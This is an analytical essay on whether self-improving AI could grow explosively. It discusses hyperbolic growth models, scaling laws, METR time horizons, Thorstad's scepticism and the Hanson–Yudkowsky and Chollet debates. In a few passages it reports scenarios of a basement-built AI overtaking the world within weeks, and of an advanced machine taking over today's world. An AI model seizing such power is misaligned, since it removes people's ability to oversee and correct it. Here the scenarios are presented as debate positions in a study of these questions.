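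Cheaper computing also did not always give each researcher more computing power. Moravec describes a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990, when the computers available to individual AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second. Researchers moved from $10 million machines to $10,000 workstations, and the fall in spending per machine cancelled out the gains in efficiency. Total computing power still grew because the number of machines rose greatly. In AI research, at least, spending per machine did not follow the steady exponential that Kurzweil assumed for society as a whole.

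### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil's longest record is a graph of major events, from the origin of life to the computer, in which the gaps between events shrink towards the present. He calls this acceleration exponential. Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-examined one of Kurzweil's graphs, which uses 27 milestones that Theodore Modis had compiled. He found that the number of milestones per year follows

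y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

with an almost perfect fit. On these data Korotayev is right about the shape. An exponential rate would take equal periods to rise tenfold. In Modis's list, the rate rises about tenfold between two billion and 200 million years ago, and tenfold again between 200,000 and 20,000 years ago. Modis himself draws a third curve. Sandberg lists him among those who expect an S-shaped curve.

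The way people choose milestones can produce a hyperbola by itself, which makes the almost perfect fit less impressive. Modis's list runs from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago, and each milestone is on average 2.3 times closer to the present than the one before. Any list with that spacing gives a hyperbola that reaches its singularity soon after the list is written. A scholar in 1500 who listed recent events in more detail than older ones, to the same degree, would have found a singularity in the sixteenth century.

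Korotayev points out that Alexander Panov, working independently in Moscow from different sources, compiled another list that gives a very similar curve. This makes it unlikely that Modis's personal taste produced the result. But both men were looking back from about 2000, so the problem of perspective remains.

Deciding what counts as one event is equally arbitrary. Modis groups the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik into a single milestone, and includes the first orangutan in another. A different choice can greatly change the projected date of the singularity. In 1947 François Meyer, whom Roodman considers perhaps the first to describe such a law, used four upswings in human history, dated 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. Each gap is about 40% as long as the last, so if the series continues, the dates converge near 2180.

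Korotayev's formula gives a rate of one shift on the scale of the Industrial Revolution per century around 1829, and about one a year at the end of 2026. One can compare this prediction with events, but the result depends on who compiles the list of shifts.

### From people to machines

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for a feedback loop in which computers speed up economic growth. He argued that the outcome depends on whether computing can replace other inputs, such as labour, or only makes them more useful. If it can replace them, falling computer prices should lead businesses to spend a growing share of their budgets on computing, and productivity growth should speed up. If it can't, computing's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and the slow-growing inputs limit overall growth. Most of his tests were negative,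 and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI systems, so his results are better evidence about ordinary computers than about machines that do research.

The population record is evidence about a loop in which land and food determined how many inventors an improvement in technology could support, and each new inventor took about two decades to raise. The exponents that Kremer and Roodman estimated combine this human process with the productivity of research. In a loop through machines, companies add researchers by buying chips and copying software. That could be much faster than raising children, but the history of farming doesn't indicate how many extra machine researchers a given improvement would pay for. On the slowdown, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that limits from human fertility might not apply where machines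 can substitute for human labour. Both the early success of von Foerster's curve and the later failure of his forecast are therefore weak evidence about whether a machine-driven explosion will happen.

Records of AI progress itself would be more relevant, but they might give little warning. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to tell a constant rate of discovery from an accelerating one. If each improvement raises capability by 10%, and the other parameters take their illustrative values, the observer needs about 29 improvements to limit the risk of either error to 5%. If growth is accelerating, those improvements arrive over about 11 months, and capability in the model becomes infinite after 17. Even this estimate assumes that the observer sees every improvement and already knows both the initial rate and how much each improvement would speed up the next.

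## From computing power to ability

Moravec and Kurzweil disagreed most about how much knowledge additional computing power produces. Moravec assumed that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed. Kurzweil argued in the 2003 correspondence that exponential gains in computing often bring only linear gains in knowledge, with chess as his example. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) explains why chess requires so much computing. If each player always has ten possible moves, a program has to examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead.

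### Returns that cancel

Kurzweil's point can turn Moravec's blow-up into steady growth. Keep Moravec's rule that each step in knowledge multiplies computing power, V = exp(W), where V is the speed of computers. But let knowledge depend on the logarithm of C, all the computation that machines have done so far:

V = exp(W)

W = log C

dC/dt = V

The exponential and the logarithm cancel, which leaves V = C and dC/dt = C. Computing power grows exponentially and knowledge grows linearly. Moravec got the same curves for people working unaided, but here machines do all the work.

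The cancellation is exact only because both links have a strength of 1. Suppose instead that W = a log C and V = exp(bW). Then

dC/dt = C^(ab)

This is the common growth formula with p = ab. If C starts at 1 and ab is 1.5, C reaches infinity at t = 2. If ab is 0.5, speed rises only linearly, as V = 1 + t/2. Logarithmic returns to computing therefore don't rule out an explosion, because each unit of knowledge might speed up computers enough to compensate. The equation no longer contains W, so the test for an explosion doesn't require a unit of knowledge. C reaches infinity in a finite time if ten times as much total computation makes computers more than ten times as fast.

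Growth is faster if the logarithm applies to the rate of discovery instead of the stock of knowledge. If dW/dt = 1 + log V and V = exp(W), then knowledge W grows exponentially and computing power V follows exp(exp(t) − 1), the double exponential that Kurzweil favoured.

### Chess, weather and oil

Thompson and colleagues collected records from five fields and compared performance with the computing power used to achieve it. In each field, multiplying computing power by the same factor always produced the same gain in performance.

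| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Offshore oil drilling by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

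The chess figure is the most convincing. It covers programs from 1957 to 2019, and the engineers behind IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had independently estimated about 200 points. The protein figure comes from only five models, and the oil figure comes from one company because the data on three other companies were too sparse or unreliable.

Better algorithms arrived alongside faster machines, so comparisons like these attribute to hardware some of the gains that came from knowledge. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that modern chess software running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, the program that beat him, needed a supercomputer.

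The straight lines can't continue indefinitely either. Three-day forecasts were still off by 3.0 degrees on average in 2017. If each tenfold increase in computing power kept reducing the error by a third of a degree, nine more would eliminate it, which is impossible because weather is chaotic.

### Scaling laws for language models

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually came next, averaged over many predictions. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a small power of each input, provided that the other inputs are plentiful:

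- L ∝ N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model
- L ∝ D^(−0.095), where D is the amount of training text
- L ∝ C^(−0.050), where C is now the computation used to train one model

Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the loss by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor:

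L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. For the researchers' own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, which takes about a hundred times the computation, would reduce it to 1.81. That halves the avoidable part of the loss but lowers the total by only 6%. If the amount of text stayed the same, even an infinitely large model would only reduce the loss to 1.85, so the supply of data can limit improvement.

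In 2026, formulas of this type still describe how much extra computation improves results with a given training method. But their constants come from the methods of 2020 and 2022, and since early 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster than such formulas would suggest.

Loss also differs from ability. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares loss to human reaction time. Reaction time correlates weakly with intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that if effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows exponentially, ability might grow linearly, exponentially "or anything in-between".

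### Linear on which scale?

In chess, how quickly the returns to computing power diminish depends on the scale used to measure strength. Ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points, so Elo ratings grow with the logarithm of computing power. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so 242 points multiply them by about four. If we measure strength by these odds, it is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.6, so returns still diminish, but not logarithmically. A millionfold increase in computing power then makes a program about 4,000 times as strong, while its Elo rating rises by six steps of 242 points.

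Neither scale is clearly the right one for ability. The best chess programs would never lose to a person, but according to the essay on y-axes, this probably doesn't make them infinitely better at chess. They win largely because they never make the clear mistakes that even the best human players sometimes make. The forum post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues for the logarithmic scale because benchmark scores plotted against the logarithm of computation form curves of about the same shape and width. That is a good reason to draw the graph that way, but it doesn't show that equal distances on the graph represent equal amounts of ability.

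Ord asked which conclusions survive a change of scale. Suppose that one researcher measures ability as A and another uses log A.

| A | log A |
|---|---|
| Exponential: exp(t) | Linear: t |
| Double exponential: exp(exp(t) − 1) | Exponential, less a constant: exp(t) − 1 |
| Hyperbolic: 1/(1 − t) | −log(1 − t), infinite at the same date |

The double exponential is super-exponential on the first scale but not on the second, so whether growth counts as super-exponential depends on the scale. A blow-up on one scale is also a blow-up on the other, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. If there is a blow-up on one measure, there is one on every similar measure, on the same date.

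### Infinity without infinite ability

Some reasonable measures are not similar in Ord's sense. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose that an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks and that the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. It averages 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five months and 100 after nine. After ten months it never fails, and the number of tasks per failure is infinite. This is a hyperbola with p = 2, even though reliability has only risen steadily from 90% to 100%.

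Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole contained one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to show that it was an artefact. Ord warns that an infinity in computational efficiency might be a similar artefact. Even with unlimited computation, an AI system might not do well at work that nobody knows how to score automatically, since much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers.

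The best-known measure of AI progress has the same property. The research group METR times human experts on software tasks and then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this is a measure of difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. METR fits a curve of the form

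probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^a)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a is 1 and h is two hours, the model completes 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

A model that solved tasks of every length without fail would have an infinite horizon. Ord thinks it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems with much less computation. He also doubts that a rising horizon would by itself shorten generation times quickly, because the horizon measures the length of tasks, not speed.

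The horizon's exponential growth also depends on the scale used to measure ability. The essay on y-axes finds that the horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points a model gains on METR's tasks, so a steady rise in the score appears as exponential growth in the horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If each minute represented the same amount of ability, that update would outweigh all previous progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings. The essay suggests that the growth is exponential because people need many times longer for a task that is only somewhat harder for them. METR's engineers completed tasks from their own code about ten times faster than the contractors it hired, although few people would call them ten times as able.

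METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola or a straight line. Growth has since sped up. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Part of this speed-up may be an artefact, because METR's suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. A long task is a chain of steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step greatly increases the chance of completing the task. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. This rises to 60% when per-step reliability is 95%, and to 90% when it is 99%. Steady progress could therefore seem to accelerate when models move from the short tasks to the long ones, which they did at about the time the trend changed.

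The measure is also least precise for the strongest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. By May 2026 METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

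### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known sceptical argument from returns to computing. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will grow exponentially or hyperbolically until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad doesn't claim that any of them makes such growth impossible.

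Thorstad begins by arguing that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and is infinite at 18. In reply, *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote, distinguishes strong and weak versions of the hypothesis and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This limits what Thorstad's argument can show, but it doesn't supply the evidence he asks for on the strong version.

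Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. He expects AI researchers to face the same problem. He is probably right, but growth can still accelerate if the amount of research done grows faster than the amount needed for each advance. Suppose that each doubling of AI efficiency requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the amount of research that AI systems do. Each doubling then takes 25% less time than the last. If it required 2.5 times as much research, each would take 25% longer. Tadepalli likewise includes diminishing returns in a model where growth can still explode.

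He also expects bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a strong objection to unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up would still be enough for Ord's decade of progress in a year. Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so today's way of improving chips can't continue for long. That implies a ceiling for this technology, but it doesn't show how far AI could get through better software or different hardware.

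The last of the five is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Thorstad relies on the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, and adds the example of computer chips. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks many readers will find implausible. If intelligence instead grows only linearly when computing grows exponentially, exponential growth in intelligence requires super-exponential growth in computing, and hyperbolic growth requires computing to grow even faster.

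Hyperbolic growth in computing power would take intelligence to infinity even if intelligence is only the logarithm of computing power, but most of the growth would come just before the end. Suppose computing power starts at 1 and follows the hyperbola that reaches infinity at year 10, and each tenfold increase adds one unit of intelligence. The first unit arrives at year 9, the second at year 9.9, and the sixth about five minutes before year 10. No research process could keep up with that, so Thorstad's objection holds in practice, even though intelligence still becomes infinite in theory.

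The evidence for slow growth in intelligence is weaker than he suggests. Two of his five examples use Elo, which is already a logarithmic scale. He challenges opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and there are now two: the odds of winning at chess and METR's time horizon. Neither proves him wrong, since nobody has shown that these are the right scales for intelligence. His argument also covers only the link from computing to ability, while an explosion depends on the link from ability back to computing too. The chess software that could have matched Kasparov on a personal computer shows that better methods can replace a great deal of hardware.

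Thorstad also criticises the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers assumed that a rise in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who differed only slightly from an average person in design ability but helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of a field, when discoveries were easiest, can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. By Ord's analysis, low returns over a limited range can't rule out a blow-up either, unless one assumes a particular formula.

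Bostrom modeled the rate of AI progress as the effort that goes into improving an AI divided by the AI's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to it, growth is hyperbolic with p = 2. Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on a scenario, roughly in line with Moore's law and software advances, in which capacity doubled every 18 months with constant effort. In the 2022 version of his paper, Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold. This seems decisive against Bostrom's use of the trend, though growth can be hyperbolic without falling recalcitrance if effort rises fast enough.

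Extra computing power might increase research output without making each AI system more able. In comments on *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic pointed out that exponentially more computation brings only linear gains in accuracy, so twice the computing power shouldn't count as twice the research. Davidson's co-author replied that it could run twice as many AI researchers, who would work on different problems instead of trying to improve one answer. The co-author imagined copying a talented engineer called Ava. A company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava is as good as the original. The critic agreed that a few copies might add output in proportion, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all her blind spots. Jones's exponent λ allows for such duplicated work, so they disagree about how far below 1 λ falls when the researchers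 are copies of one another.

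## Inherited knowledge or better thinking as the scarce input

Since the 1980s, AI researchers have argued over whether a machine's ability comes mostly from a large store of inherited knowledge or from good reasoning. A company that copied a talented engineer would get both her knowledge and her way of thinking, but to build a better engineer, it would need to know which of these made her good. If a machine's ability comes mostly from inherited knowledge, a new system has to acquire that knowledge before it can improve on it, but if reasoning matters more, a system that reasons better might quickly work out much of the knowledge for itself.

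### The knowledge principle

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum made the classic case for knowledge in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They proposed the "knowledge principle", which holds that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific facts, methods, rules of thumb and other things it knows about that task, and much less because of general reasoning methods.

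One example is Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For one compound of carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen, geometry alone allowed about 43 million arrangements of the atoms. Three kinds of chemical knowledge cut the list to about 1.1 million, and adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements cut it to one. A blind search would have needed a computer about 43 million times as fast to achieve the same speedup.

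Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that learning obeyed the same principle, so a program that knew little would learn slowly. Lenat's program AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for exploring them. AM and its successor, Eurisko, produced many surprises but eventually stalled, which Lenat blamed on their small initial stock of knowledge.

The paper also sketches how the speed of learning depends on the amount already known, with one curve for each of three ways to learn:

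- People can enter knowledge by hand, at a roughly constant rate.
- A program can learn from people by reading and conversation. This becomes faster than rediscovering things once the program is fluent, but it stops at the frontier of human knowledge, where nobody can supply the next fact.
- A program can make its own discoveries, slowly at first and then faster and faster.

Discovery is the only way to keep learning past the frontier of human knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that nobody would know whether the curve for discovery bent upwards or downwards beyond that point until a program got there.

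Learning can speed up forever without a blow-up, in which knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of knowledge, for example, knowledge grows only as the square of time. A blow-up requires the rate to rise faster than knowledge itself, and the paper gives no formula that would show whether it does.

Lenat started Cyc in 1984, a project to enter the first batch of common-sense knowledge by hand. He and Feigenbaum estimated that people know roughly a million things worth entering, which would take two person-centuries of work and $50 million. Lenat (1995) described this hand-built store as a "critical mass" that would let Cyc learn by reading from the mid-1990s. Cyc's makers now claim 25 million entries, but the expected takeoff in learning by reading never happened.

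### One insight or a million

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible, whereas Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky took Hanson's fondness for Cyc as a sign that they had "extremely different pictures of how intelligence works". He proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Yudkowsky thought Cyc would turn out to know almost nothing about the real world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written about 15 years later, quotes the test at length.

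Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in 2011. In his summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. In Yudkowsky's scenario, one team builds an AI in a basement and it overtakes the world within weeks. The AI would start with almost no knowledge and would have to learn faster than everyone else combined. Hanson thought this very unlikely, because most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his article for IEEE Spectrum, credits most of these improvements to builders and users rather than research labs. The things people use most therefore improve most, which would put a basement AI with hardly any users at a disadvantage.

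Yudkowsky replied in the live debate that one or two insights might be enough. He said existing knowledge would be no barrier because the machine could download it from the internet. The machine would also think quickly, and at a million times human speed, a year of thought takes 31 seconds. He said the time since Socrates would pass in about eight hours, though the correct figure is about 21. Hanson objected that fast computers had existed for decades without greatly changing economic growth. Yudkowsky answered that those computers had been running spreadsheets, not the algorithms in a human head.

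Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions were closer than they sounded. Both accepted that a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could probably take over today's world. Hanson agreed that a brain-sized machine could be vastly more powerful than a brain. He would call most of what made it powerful "content", while Yudkowsky might call it "architecture", but Hanson expected it to consist of a million little pieces. They disagreed about how many pieces there are and whether one group could assemble them before anyone else. Hanson made an exception for computer models of scanned human brains, because a slightly faulty copy would be useless but the first accurate one would bring all the contents of a head at once.

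### Apes and culture

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the power of better thinking was human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that evolution had not needed exponentially more effort for each large gain in intelligence. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version "incredibly oversimplified" but reached roughly the same conclusion from a more detailed one. He added that people had achieved everything since the invention of farming without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent of both, so he expected its growth to be much steeper.

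Hanson attributed the human advantage to culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but he argued that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it, such as language and free hands. Once humans crossed that threshold, they could accumulate insights without further change in their brains. Hanson's account explains better than Yudkowsky's why people with essentially modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for most of their history.

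Yudkowsky's counterexample was Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up in a research centre. Kanzi picked up some human skills by watching researchers teach his mother, but he never became a scientist. Hanson thought apes could do many jobs in human society if they were willing to take orders. That might be true of simple jobs, but it doesn't explain why an ape surrounded by human culture can absorb so little of it.

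### Intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, took the cultural argument further in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, including its books, computers and mathematics, and that each brain is one module of that system. A gifted person 10,000 years ago never learned to read and probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language or other human behaviour. Chollet expected that no single AI could build a better one, because building a superhuman AI takes a whole civilisation.

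In his view, AI systems would simply join civilisation's long-running process of self-improvement, which has produced only linear progress. Physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expected intelligence to keep rising linearly.

Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that this fact is trivial and not useful for understanding the limits of AI. The average includes worlds without patterns, in which a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is just as likely to land tails next. In the real world, patterns tend to continue, and some minds are better than others at finding them.

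Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that the example of wild children doesn't show how much of intelligence is stored in culture, because the visual cortex also fails to develop without light, even though light doesn't supply its design. Against the claim that progress is linear, he pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but blamed human bureaucracies.

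Chollet claimed that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster but their computers speed up less. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast. If the researchers kept working in the same way, a 50-fold speed-up would require that they had spent only about 2% of their time on anything other than thinking. If they had spent even a tenth of it waiting for experiments, progress could be at most ten times as fast. Yudkowsky expected them to adapt by running smaller experiments, but his figure still depends on thought being by far the scarcest input. Chollet's claim is also too strong, because a tenfold speed-up would show that brains had been a bottleneck.

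Kanzi, a bonobo with access to human culture, and wild children, who have human brains but grow up without that culture, both develop only limited abilities. This suggests that knowledge and skill depend on each other, at least in apes and people, and that a large amount of one can't make up for a severe lack of the other.

### One machine against the economy

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall asked whether a machine could improve itself alone. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) notes that critics call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", and that attempts to build such a system had failed for half a century. Hall later argued that the process would need "hyperhuman" ability, roughly what others call superintelligence, just to get started. This is a catch-22, a term Lenat and Feigenbaum also used for needing knowledge in order to learn.

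A lone machine competes with everyone else who is improving AI. Suppose that 10,000 researchers double the performance of AI every year, and that one AI system can do the work of 100 of them. If progress is proportional to effort, that system working alone would at first improve at a rate that would take a century to double its performance. Even if the researchers duplicate so much work that λ is only 0.5, doubling would take ten years at the initial rate. The AI would do better to sell its services and buy the improvements that others make.

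prhodes, in *Human-AGI Integration and Trade*, summarises how Hall expected this to develop. The first AIs would be few and would trade with people for things they couldn't make. As their numbers and accumulated knowledge grew, they would come to trade only with each other, and would advance far beyond people. Hall therefore did not rule out machines leaving humanity behind, but he expected a community of them to do it.

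Yudkowsky doubted that large groups are as formidable as they look. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a single game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players. Kasparov won, and Yudkowsky concluded that human brains combine very inefficiently because speech carries so little information. But chess is unusually ill-suited to a crowd, since all the players have to agree on one move at a time, while researchers can work on thousands of problems at once and share whatever succeeds.

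Vinding adds in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even if a million times as many agents worked on better software, other bottlenecks, such as hardware production and energy, would soon appear. On this view, an intelligence explosion depends on whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

### An illustration with two variables

A simple model shows how the choice between knowledge and skill affects growth. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its exponents. Let S be skill at reasoning and K the stock of knowledge:

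ability = S × K^c

dK/dt = ability^a × K^b

The exponent c describes how much knowledge adds to ability, and a describes how much ability speeds up discovery. The exponent b covers any other effect of existing knowledge, and is negative if new ideas get harder to find. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dK/dt = S^a × K^(ac+b)

If skill never changes, the model reduces to the common growth formula with p = ac + b. Knowledge still reaches infinity in finite time if ac + b is above 1, so an explosion doesn't require improvement in reasoning. A higher fixed level of skill only makes the explosion happen sooner.

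If skill also rises, growth can explode even where knowledge alone would not make it do so. In the table, a and c are both 1, and K starts at 1 with the same initial growth rate in every case.

| Ability | b | Skill | K at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S × K | 0.5 | Fixed at 1 | Infinite |
| S × K | −0.5 | Fixed at 1 | 4 |
| S × K | −0.5 | Equal to K | Infinite |
| The smaller of S and K | 0.5 | Fixed at 2 | 8 |

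The second and third rows show why Yudkowsky thought that human history provides little evidence about AI. Human brains have changed little since the invention of farming, so S has stayed roughly fixed, and the historical record can't show what happens when it rises.

Multiplying S by K assumes that either can replace the other. With c = 1, a machine that knows a thousandth as much as its rivals can match them by being a thousand times as skilled. Hanson doubted this. The last row assumes that skill and knowledge are complements, so ability depends on whichever is in shorter supply. Knowledge follows the same curve as in the first row until it reaches 2, when skill becomes the limit. After that it keeps growing but never becomes infinite. If knowledge can grow only slowly, for example because people enter it by hand, better reasoning soon stops helping. The examples of Kanzi and wild children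 fit the version with complements better.

### Games without teachers

AI systems allow a more direct test because engineers can vary what a machine inherits. The first version of AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned from a large collection of human Go games. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any person. AlphaZero then did the same in chess and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

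Yudkowsky considered this strong evidence for his side, since the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content.

AlphaGo Zero needed knowledge but could produce its own by playing against itself. It played about 4.9 million games in those three days, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day. The rules of Go determine the result of every game, so the program always had accurate feedback. Self-play can't show how a drug affects patients. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information, started from human games. It wrongly says the same of OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2, which learned from self-play with rewards that people had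 designed.

### Models that read everything

Language models are better evidence for Hanson and Lenat. Engineers train them on a large share of everything people have written, and according to the retrospective, Google's PaLM 2 paper credits more people with work on data than on architecture. The most general AI systems so far have therefore also inherited the most knowledge.

Machines learned human knowledge by reading from the start, without the hand-coding Lenat thought they would need first. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to absorb the internet quickly, and a fairly simple, general design proved able to. Human knowledge was essential but not scarce, because any company with enough computing power could use much the same text. This knowledge gives every system a high starting value of K, so it does little to hold back a newcomer.

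Hanson had also predicted that AI designs would converge, so that improvements in one system would help others. The retrospective considers him clearly right, since nearly all leading systems now use the same basic design, the transformer. Some commenters disagreed, pointing out that a language model can learn from another's output but has no good way to take over its internal knowledge, and that companies mostly train new models from scratch.

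Factual knowledge and reasoning also depend on different resources. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) found that shrinking models by more than 30% substantially reduced their recall of facts from training, while shrinking them by 60–70% largely preserved their ability to work with information supplied in the prompt. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that, for a fixed amount of computation, answering factual questions benefited more from larger models, and writing code benefited more from extra training data.

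The first result fits Yudkowsky's view that good thinking might be compact, since facts seem to take up much more space than the methods for using them. The second shows that a compact skill can still be hard to learn, since a model may need a great deal of human text to acquire it. Reasoning can still improve a lot after a model has read most of the available text, as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

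### New theorems from old knowledge

In mathematics, better reasoning can add knowledge when the facts are already available. Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated by multiplying and adding entries of a square table of numbers, like the determinant but without the minus signs. The proofs show that the number of steps needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

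Neither proof required a new measurement of the world. Specialists had access to the relevant literature and still couldn't find a proof, so the missing input was more or better thinking. This counts against Chollet's view that the environment, not the brain, limits intelligence, and supports Yudkowsky's claim that people could discover much more from what they already know.

Hanson's side can reply that the AI systems were trained on far more mathematics than any one person could read. A proof may depend on combining ideas from fields that few people know together, and in that case breadth of knowledge was decisive. The proofs alone are not enough to tell whether broader knowledge or better reasoning produced them. Mathematics also resembles Go in that a computer can check each step of a proof, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about fields that depend on experiments.

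AI systems have now passed the frontier in Lenat and Feigenbaum's sketch, at least in mathematics, and are learning by discovery. Whether the curve bends upwards past the frontier depends on how much each new theorem helps them find the next, and we can't tell that from the solution of one old problem.

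## Knowledge that has to come from the outside world

A machine cut off from the world could keep proving theorems, but it couldn't find out whether a new drug works. Moravec's computers-only equations don't distinguish between knowledge gained by reasoning and knowledge gained by observation. If a self-improving system needs many facts that only observation can supply, its knowledge depends less on computing power than he assumed.

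### What calculation can add

In a mailing-list discussion called *A model of RSI*, the programmer Matt Mahoney (2008) proposed a strict definition of recursive self-improvement, in which the system uses no external information beyond what was available at the start. He therefore excluded machine learning, human education and economic development.

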